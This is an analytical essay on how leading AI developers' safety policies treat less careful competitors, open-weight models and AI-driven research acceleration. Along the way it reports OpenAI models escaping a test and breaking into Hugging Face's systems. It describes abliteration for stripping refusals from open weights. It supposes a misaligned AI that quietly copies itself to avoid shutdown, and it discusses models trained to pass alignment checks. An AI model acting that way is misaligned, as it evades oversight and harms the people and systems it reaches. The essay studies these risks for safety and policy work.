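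Published lags would not show the early stages of a runaway lead, because they measure how long ago the leader had the rival's present capability. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and doubles its speed, while a rival continues at the old pace. After another six months, the leader has made a year's worth of progress at the old rate and the rival half a year's. The rival would now need 12 months to reach the leader's present capability, so the lead has doubled. The measured lag is still six months, because the rival has only just reached the point where the leader stood six months ago.

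The rival may also speed up once its own AI is good enough to help with research. If it does so at the same capability level as the leader did, the lead stays at six months, but in that time the leader now makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. The leader has no more calendar time for alignment than before, and has twice as much new capability to align each month.

The dangerous case for a careful leader is one where it stops while its rival speeds up. If the rival doubles its pace, a gap that would have taken six months to close takes three. The leader might well stop because it doesn't trust AI systems to do its research. The rival can speed up by paying for access to the leader's public models instead of building its own AI to do so. tilmanr and Schaeffer think this is one of the ways American companies help Chinese ones.

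METR's estimate of the doubling covers one company and tasks that are easy to specify, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. About six weeks earlier, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI said in a podcast interview, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), that the data OpenAI and Anthropic had published were not very strong evidence of imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. The most striking figure he had seen was that OpenAI researchers' spending on its coding agent was doubling every month, and he thought this might partly reflect what OpenAI chose to count. METR saw data that Denain had not, so its estimate deserves more weight for Anthropic's present speed, but it doesn't show that the speed will keep increasing.

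### Models that nobody can recall

Safety plans have to treat open-weight models separately from trailing companies, because there is no developer left to persuade. Regulators also can't order anyone to fix or withdraw these models, since nobody knows how many copies exist or who is running them.

Conditions attached to a release don't help much. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were put to Chinese military use although their licence forbade it. Built-in safeguards are weak as well. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks. CAISI adds that these results show only how easily a user can misuse the model by prompting it. Someone with the weights can also remove the model's tendency to refuse, for example through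 abliteration, which finds the direction in the model's internal states associated with refusal and deletes it.

Researchers are looking for safeguards that are harder to remove, such as keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of such text, and their other abilities didn't suffer. They could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool.

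Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is promising against misuse, but it would do little against loss of control. A developer can leave out knowledge about viruses, but leaving out the ability to plan, write software or deceive people would make the model useless, and a misaligned AI would need little more than those abilities. An alignment solution for open-weight models would have to survive retraining by people who want to remove it, and no published method has come close to showing that for a very capable model.

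Meanwhile, ordinary businesses are adopting these models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and they warn that removing the models later would take years. Companies choose the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models as an alternative. That might reduce dependence on China, but a model's origin matters little to the problem of less careful developers, and a strong American open-weight model could not be recalled either.

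Hardware requirements limit who can run such models, but only temporarily. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from a year or less earlier. If this pattern holds for the most dangerous capabilities, a state that monitors large data centres to restrict who can run dangerous AI has about a year from when a capability first appears until ordinary computers can run it.

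### Using the lag to prepare

If dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, society could use the time before they do, which Helen Toner (2025) calls an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. Reaching a new capability for the first time is very expensive, so at first only a few companies have it, and others follow as the cost falls. Toner thinks that trying to stop the spread would require increasingly intrusive control, and that governments should use the buffer to build defences. AISI also treats the lag of open-weight models as preparation time for defenders who can already use the best closed models.

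Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, likewise call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also argue that how quickly AI affects the world will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI capability. This could slow attackers, who also have to learn to use new tools, but it could also slow hospitals and water companies, which would have to change their habits within a buffer of four to seven months.

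When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a flaw, the corrected code is public for a while before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Repairing flaws faster therefore also gives attackers more information, unless users get the repairs at once. Open-weight models can also help defenders. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, published by The Next Web, reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang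 can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

The lag between the leading developer and the others works better as a buffer against misuse than against loss of control. The first company to have a capability that criminals could misuse can study it safely, warn others and help them prepare before criminals get it. But if AI is misaligned, the first system to have a dangerous capability may itself be the threat, in which case there is no buffer. If the leader has a working alignment solution, its own systems are safe, and the buffer is the time until someone else builds an equally capable system without the solution.

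Some defences would help against both criminals and AIs acting on their own. Secure software is harder for either to break into, and laboratories that check orders for synthetic DNA can refuse both. But a criminal usually wants something particular, such as money. An AI that wants to avoid being shut down could spend months gathering resources and copying itself while doing nothing that looks like an attack, and defenders would have to notice it without knowing what to look for. Preparation also never ends, because a new level of capability spreads every few months. If progress doubles in speed, society has to prepare for twice as large a step during each buffer.

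Defenders' best hope is to have stronger AI than the systems they are defending against. A model that would be very dangerous today might be manageable in a year, when thousands of better, properly aligned models are guarding against it. This is Karnofsky's defensive deployment, which fails if the careful developers fall behind or if attack is much easier than defence. The owners of the networks that need protection would also have to give the defenders' AI access. A lead over less careful developers is a useful addition to a plan for dealing with them, but careful developers still need the plan itself.

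### Whether reckless developers are too incompetent to matter

Plans for dealing with developers who ignore safety might be unnecessary if those developers were also bad at building AI. Building dangerous AI presumably takes first-rate researchers and careful engineering, and developers who have both may be more likely to understand the risks. A company that can't control its models would also struggle to sell them.

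*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that cutting corners is often a competitive strategy. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's managers played down flaws in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people, yet both companies are still giants in their industries. In July 2025, xAI won a contract from the US Department of Defense while its chatbot was still identifying itself as Adolf Hitler.

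Volkswagen and Boeing show that a competent company can be reckless, but both were giants long before their scandals, so they tell us less about whether a reckless newcomer could reach the frontier. The measurements of Chinese models are better evidence of that. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it, and it helped with every attack CAISI asked it to develop. Kimi K3, which was stronger still, attempted everything the two institutes asked of it. Both companies are competent, and both released very capable models with weaker safeguards than their American competitors use. Neither is indifferent to safety in every respect; Z.ai, for example, helped write a framework for managing the risks of open models.

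Still, the objection is partly right. The developers with the weakest safeguards in these tests are behind the leaders, and a lag of four to nine months is useful. But a less careful developer only needs to reach the level at which AI becomes dangerous, not win the race, and the cost of reaching any given level keeps falling. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, projects that a few companies will continue to dominate the frontier while many capabilities behind it become cheap and widely available. The number of developers who can reach a fixed level would then grow every year, with later ones needing less skill than the first and people who download an open-weight model needing even less.

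## Anthropic's commitments that depend on its competitors

Under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic takes some precautions only if it is far ahead of its competitors or if they are careful too. Anthropic first published the policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. Until 2026, the policy centered on a promise about Anthropic's own models, with a footnote containing an exception in case competitors were careless.

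### The original promise and its exception

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy set capability thresholds, such as being able to significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards each one required.

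If a model needed safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance. If that was impossible, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the parameters if it couldn't protect them from theft. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

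Anthropic's old policy included an exception, in a footnote to the rule on changing the policy. If another developer passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

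### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0 in February. One was the ambiguity that Karnofsky calls a grey zone, which weakened Anthropic's case for asking others to act. Another was that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. A third was that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic's example was SL5, a security standard from the research organisation RAND, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND calls it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

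Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) opens with the argument about competitors. This version took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It therefore wants to judge its decisions by the total risk from all developers.

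Anthropic now argues that stopping could make the world less safe, which goes further than its claim in the old footnote that it would add little risk by continuing.

### What Appendix A promises

Appendix A of the policy lists three situations in which competitors' progress or conduct creates a duty for Anthropic. The first two concern only "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

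| Situation | Evidence needed | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
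| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own, and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily delay anything |

The commitment in the first row is the only one that uses a lead to gain time for safety. It would be hard to trigger now, because OpenAI's best public model is roughly level with Anthropic's and Anthropic can't see most of what its competitors haven't released.

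The policy doesn't define how many months count as "soon" or how large a lead counts as "significant". Anthropic needs clear evidence about competitors to start the delay, but it can end the delay once it no longer believes it has such a lead.

A delay also shrinks the lead that justifies it. If Anthropic has a lead of *L* months, counts a lead above *m* months as significant and slows to a fraction *s* of its rivals' speed, the duty to delay lasts (L−m)/(1−s) months. With invented values of *L* = 6 and *m* = 3, a complete pause would last three months and a slowdown to half speed would last six. If Anthropic still had no strong safety argument by then, it could go ahead anyway under the first row. This row also doesn't require Anthropic to do anything about the approaching rival in the meantime.

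The commitment in the second row applies only if every competitor has strong safeguards. If four have them and a fifth does not, Anthropic has no duty to delay. The commitment is useful once everyone is already careful, because other companies can then be confident that Anthropic won't exploit their caution. But if all companies adopted the same rule, none of them would have to be the first to act carefully.

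Whether trailing developers count also matters. The best Chinese models are several months behind, and a company six months away from a highly capable model may or may not qualify as developing one "soon". If it qualifies, the first row doesn't apply, and if its safeguards are also weak, neither does the second.

The third row covers the possibility that Anthropic is the less careful developer. If a competitor adopted a much better alignment solution, Anthropic would have to make a serious effort to match or surpass it. This duty applies to models of any capability, and even to an expensive solution, as long as adopting it would cost Anthropic about as much as it cost the competitor, or less. The duty does not apply if the solution would cost Anthropic considerably more, for example because it depends on how the competitor trains its models.

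### A close rival with weak safeguards

None of the three rows applies when a careless competitor is close behind, level or ahead. This is the situation that less careful developers are most likely to create, and Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in it. It says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic added this statement in version 3.1, in April 2026, and described that version's changes as mostly clarifications.

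Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, giving its assessment of the dangers from its models and its reasons for continuing. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but continues partly because other developers' systems would pose risks anyway, it must use the report to compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe any benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

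The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve these reports. If the comparison with competitors played a major role in a report, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve it too. (The trust is meant to consist of independent trustees with no financial interest in the company.) So when a competitor is careless, Anthropic has to explain more and convince more people, but it isn't forced to stop.

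Whether Anthropic should continue depends on how its presence affects the risk from other developers. Suppose a rival's AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and Anthropic's has an independent 5% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 24%. A unilateral pause by Anthropic would reduce this to 20% if nothing else changed.

Anthropic's argument works only if its continued work makes the rival's AI less dangerous, for instance by producing safety methods that the rival adopts or defences that protect others. In this example, that work would have to reduce the rival's risk from 20% to below about 16%. This is possible, but the policy contains no estimate of the effect. The company also has to judge how dangerous its competitors are, as in Karnofsky's comparison of action risk and inaction risk. Two companies that each consider the other more reckless could both use the argument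 to continue.

### Company plans and industry-wide recommendations

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has had two lists of safeguards. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies. The second covers safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

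The two lists differ little for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic already has safeguards for these models and expects to satisfy both lists. The lists differ much more for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic's own plans for such AI are mostly things it will work on, such as research into unusually strong security. It also plans to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for threats, including suspicious behaviour by its own staff and models. It plans to test its models' alignment systematically and report the results.

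Under the industry list, a developer should be able to argue strongly that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and that nobody, even with the backing of a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause one by using its models or stealing their parameters. The second argument should also cover malicious insiders, so the controls have to work even against the company's chief executive. Anthropic could carry out everything on its own list and still be unable to make these arguments.

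The recommended level of security depends on who remains outside a safety regime. Anthropic thinks developers under a credible industry-wide regime wouldn't need to protect their parameters from one another, only from the strongest plausible thief outside it. It expects this to require roughly SL4, one level below the SL5 standard. But if a leading state stayed outside and made stealing a model a top priority, SL4 might not be enough. Persuading that state to join could then protect the models better than any security a company could build, but only if the state kept to the agreement, because a covert project would have the same reason to steal.

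Anthropic would like outside bodies to implement its recommendations by deciding which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. It also wants countries to coordinate their rules to avoid a race to the bottom, and smaller developers to be spared unnecessary work. Sparing smaller developers is reasonable now but could leave a gap as dangerous capabilities get cheaper to develop.

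Until such bodies have power over everyone, Anthropic relies on setting an example, solving technical problems and lobbying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation. The policy itself contains no means of stopping a less careful developer, so it relies on regulation in the long term, and that regulation may not arrive in time.

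### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

The threshold for automating AI research is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. Anthropic meets it if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five, or it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate. If a year's normal progress were equivalent to multiplying compute by 9, a year at twice that rate would be equivalent to multiplying it by 81.

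This second route requires the rate of progress to double relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation is substantially responsible, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. In the first, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

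A day earlier, Anthropic had said it didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

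METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. However, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold by that date.

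Meeting the threshold means Anthropic should carry out the plans on its own list. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company has already finished one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, completed in October 2026. The goal was for it to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic also has to get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk themselves. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version and can publish criticism, but can't stop Anthropic from proceeding.

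None of this requires Anthropic to pause. The November finding suggests that Anthropic may soon have a highly capable model, which is one of the two conditions for the first row of Appendix A. The other is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and Anthropic can hardly have that evidence when OpenAI is so close. The second row requires strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have such a model has strong safeguards. If Anthropic has neither kind of evidence, it has said only that it would strongly consider pausing.

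The 2025 version would have been much stricter. Its threshold for AI research was similar, though it measured progress against a different period. A model above that threshold required, at a minimum, security that could prevent theft by state-level attackers. Karnofsky thinks this is not achievable for now without a pause or something close to it. A comparable finding under the 2025 version might therefore have forced Anthropic to choose between a very long pause and the exception in the footnote.

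Soon afterwards, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Appendix A doesn't appear to require this, so the pause is some evidence that Anthropic will act without a binding promise. But pausing general release doesn't necessarily stop a company from using its new models internally, where they speed up AI research.

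### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Critics can point to the plain wording of the old policy, in which Anthropic told the public that it would not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He admits that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

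Readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about an earlier description of responsible scaling policies, in which developers promise to delay AI if necessary until their safeguards are ready. One pointed out that the description also discussed escape clauses and expected change to come mainly through government policy. Another found it strange to read the promise as applying only if other groups also delayed.

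Before version 3.0, Anthropic's promise to stop had a public exception. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards once a particular competitor had crossed a threshold without equivalent protection, or was about to. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the promise before this condition was met. Even in July 2026, the company wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it, had not yet arisen.

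A second criticism is that Anthropic has replaced fixed limits with its own judgement. Anthropic decides whether its lead is significant, whether a competitor's safeguards are strong and whether its own safety argument is good enough, and it has a large financial interest in the answers. According to *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is offering about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise roughly $56 billion to $63 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the original filing to mean that Anthropic's business will lose to its rivals unless the company achieves recursive self-improvement, and he concludes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own.

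The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to balance these pressures, since its trustees are meant to have no financial interest and can generally choose a majority of the board. Mowshowitz objects that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

In Anthropic's defence, the old limits also depended on judgement. The company had left its safeguards for the most capable models largely undefined, and for some thresholds, nobody could say exactly when a model had crossed them. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about these constraints than to retain commitments that a company won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without putting enough in their place.

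In the new policy, Anthropic is more honest about what it would do in a close race, which helps anyone who might otherwise have relied on it to stop. But a commitment that depends on competitors doesn't have to be this vague. Anthropic could say how many months of lead it considers significant, or let an outside reviewer decide, without promising to stop while a careless rival continues.

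## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and technical researchers say about other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reserve the right to take fewer precautions if their competitors take too few, though they say less about this than Anthropic does. OpenAI has also promised to stop competing if a careful developer is close to building AGI first.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worries that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race without enough time for safety. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It would work out the details case by case, but it describes a typical trigger as "a better-than-even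 chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful developer and help it instead addresses careless developers only indirectly. Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of OpenAI and ten months ahead of everyone else. If OpenAI keeps the promise, the company's lead grows to ten months and it gains OpenAI's help. The promise would also be useful if OpenAI were the less careful developer, because OpenAI would then have to support a competitor with a working alignment solution instead of racing against it.

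The promise seems unlikely to take effect now. OpenAI would have to conclude that a competitor is careful, close to AGI and ahead, but its own best public model is roughly level with Anthropic's. The two-year trigger is also hard to apply when leads are only a few months, since several companies could have a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years and the Charter doesn't explain which of them OpenAI should assist. OpenAI also argues in the Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, which gives it a reason to keep racing until the trigger is met.

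The promise gained some official backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the new company would publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. According to Delaware News (2025), Delaware's attorney general obtained a similar commitment before agreeing not to object. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) criticizes the new structure but welcomes this commitment as an important concession. It adds that the promise is not legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

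Six months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), published *Our principles*, a new list that leaves out the promise. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That goes a little too far, because OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in August 2026 and hasn't withdrawn its commitments to the two states. But OpenAI would probably have mentioned the promise if it expected to act on it.

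Altman writes that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone. He expects periods in which OpenAI has to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to make sure they have solved serious alignment problems before OpenAI goes further. This covers more situations than OpenAI's Charter does, including one where no developer is clearly ahead. But Altman doesn't explain what OpenAI would do if the other developers refused to take part.

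### A rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it must have them during development as well.

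Suppose a rival of OpenAI releases a model that can help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, and users can bypass its safeguards in an afternoon. OpenAI has an equally capable model, but its own safeguards aren't ready.

The rival's release allows OpenAI to consider lowering the safeguards it requires for biological capabilities, though not for the other two kinds of capability. Without that release, OpenAI would have to hold its model back. Before lowering the safeguards, it must "rigorously confirm" what has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival and share information that supports this claim. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the framework, mentions only a rival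 *releasing* such a system, but under the framework itself, developing one can be enough.

Being more protective than a company with almost no safeguards is easy, so the limit on overall risk matters most. Suppose attackers try OpenAI's model first and then the rival's, and the rival's safeguards stop half of them. If an attacker's chances with the two models are independent and OpenAI's safeguards stop 99%, about 50.5% of attackers get help from at least one model. If OpenAI weakens its safeguards so that they stop only 60%, the share rises to 70%. But the people who get past OpenAI's weaker safeguards may be the most skilled attackers, who would have got past the rival's anyway. In that case the share stays at about 50%, and OpenAI has added almost nothing to the risk.

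OpenAI would therefore need to know whether its safeguards stop people whom the rival's don't. This would be hard to measure well soon after a release, when the commercial pressure to match the rival is greatest. The clause also doesn't specify how large an increase in risk counts as meaningful.

This reasoning works much less well for misaligned AI than for misuse. An attacker needs only one helpful model, so a second may make little difference. But a misaligned model from OpenAI would add a separate danger, which the rival's carelessness would not reduce. The clause does not distinguish between misuse and misalignment, and it also applies to Critical models.

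Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal leaders, assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' deployments. A careless rival raises that baseline, so the group could find weaker safeguards sufficient without invoking the clause on rivals. The framework doesn't clearly require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly.

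OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, but with some supervision. According to Not For Private Gain, a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can stop a release even when the framework would permit it. The company's directors must also consider only its mission, not profit, in decisions about safety and security. These are stronger checks than the framework's, although all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring was completed.

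Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the new version, argued more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" even without the clause. The reviewer noted that only the cybersecurity category triggered safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

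Google DeepMind gives itself more freedom in the same situation. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), which compares the three companies' policies, quotes the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as saying that the company's adoption of the framework's measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". OpenAI must confirm a particular rival's conduct before lowering its safeguards, but Google DeepMind's condition could apply if the field as a whole is slow to act. The quoted sentence doesn't require the company to announce a change or maintain a minimum level of protection.

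If Google DeepMind's own model in the example lacked adequate safeguards, the company "might" pause deployment or further development. Its AGI Safety Council would have to approve a safety case, a formal argument that the safeguards are good enough, before the company could make the model generally available. This requirement would prevent a careless release if the council kept its standards high, but the company has left itself free to change those standards.

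Google DeepMind recommends that the whole industry adopt security equivalent to SL4 for AI that can fully automate AI research, and according to *All the labs AI safety plans* it will not do so alone. It has a good reason to make this measure collective. A thief can steal such a model from whichever company protects it worst, so one company's expensive security achieves little if several others have equally capable models. The argument is weaker when one company is ahead, because no other company then has an equally capable model to steal. It is also weaker for alignment, because a company that aligns its own model removes one source of danger whatever the others do.

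In the example, Anthropic would not have to delay, but if it decided to continue because of the rival, it would have to explain that decision. None of the three policies gives a company a way to make the rival's model safer or get it withdrawn. If the model is open-weight, even persuading the rival would come too late.

### OpenAI's framework after Astra

When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it expected to revise the document before any of its models reached Critical capability. It would halt further development until it had specified safeguards for such a model. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capability. Weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

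OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company slowed down. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The company said it made these decisions because of the risks from its own models, and it didn't make them depend on what competitors did. Like Anthropic's pause in November, this is some evidence that a leading company will slow down on its own, at least briefly and after a public embarrassment.

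OpenAI estimates that the monitoring in its new safeguards adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run a model) for the work it monitors. A rival that skipped this monitoring could do the same work with about a sixth less compute. This alignment tax is noticeable, but it is a much smaller disadvantage than falling months behind.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had Critical capability and still referred readers to the framework's April 2025 version. In its August announcement, OpenAI promised better coverage of training and deployment but didn't mention the clause on rivals. A rewrite would be a good opportunity to limit that clause to misuse, where it makes the most sense.

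OpenAI predicts in its cybersecurity action plan that the most advanced hacking capabilities are unlikely to stay with a few American labs for long. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. OpenAI wants governments to make developers secure their systems, and to place the same duty on businesses that host or deploy models. The duty on businesses could cover companies that run someone else's open-weight model, which no developer's own policy can do.

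OpenAI increasingly relies on governments to deal with careless developers. By November 2026 it was also calling for shared safety standards, in *People must remain in control of the future*.

### Plans for aligning the first AI researchers

Some safety researchers have written more technical plans, mostly about how a company can trust the first AI systems able to do AI research. A company could use such systems to work on alignment much faster than people can, but a misaligned system might sabotage the work. These plans deal with other developers mainly by assuming how much time those developers will leave the company to do this work.

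Sam Bowman's *Putting up Bumpers*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in 2025, is a plan for AI with roughly the abilities of human experts. The name comes from the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. A developer trains a model as well as it can, then checks it for misalignment with many different methods, such as examining its internal states and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If a check finds a problem, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training and tries again. Once the model passes, the developer deploys it and keeps monitoring it.

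Bowman thinks no single check is reliable enough, but about half a dozen good ones could be. If each check independently has a 50% chance of catching a misaligned model, six would miss it about 1.6% of the time and two would miss it 25% of the time. A developer in a hurry could easily settle for two. It would also run a greater risk of training a model to pass the checks without becoming aligned. Bowman thinks a developer with an excellent full set could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without undermining the checks, but with only two or three, a handful of repetitions could be enough to produce a misaligned model that passes.

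Even a well-resourced company may fail to use the checks it has. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI monitored its coding agents and its most advanced reinforcement learning, but not every test and training run in which models could use tools. Bowman's plan requires a developer to use its safeguards consistently, and competition makes this difficult.

In 2025, Bowman thought it plausible that AI able to automate much of AI research was a couple of years away. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automating research suggests his estimate was close. He believed that a thorough science of alignment could take many years, and that developers couldn't count on having that long because of competition, weak regulation and the benefits of deploying powerful AI.

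Bowman thinks it is prudent for a company to investigate warning signs more deeply if it has reasonable assurance that others aren't already taking much greater risks, so a careless rival could lead even a careful company to investigate less. If alignment turns out to be slow and expensive, the plan works only if competition and regulation leave developers enough time. Bowman suggests that developers share repeatable lessons with competitors and governments, but offers no way to make competitors use them.

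Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, makes similar assumptions in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He asks what a company should do if it expects to have, by 2027, AI that can replace its top researchers and will accept a delay of no more than three months. He assumes that nobody is willing to stop racing and that there will be no major treaties.

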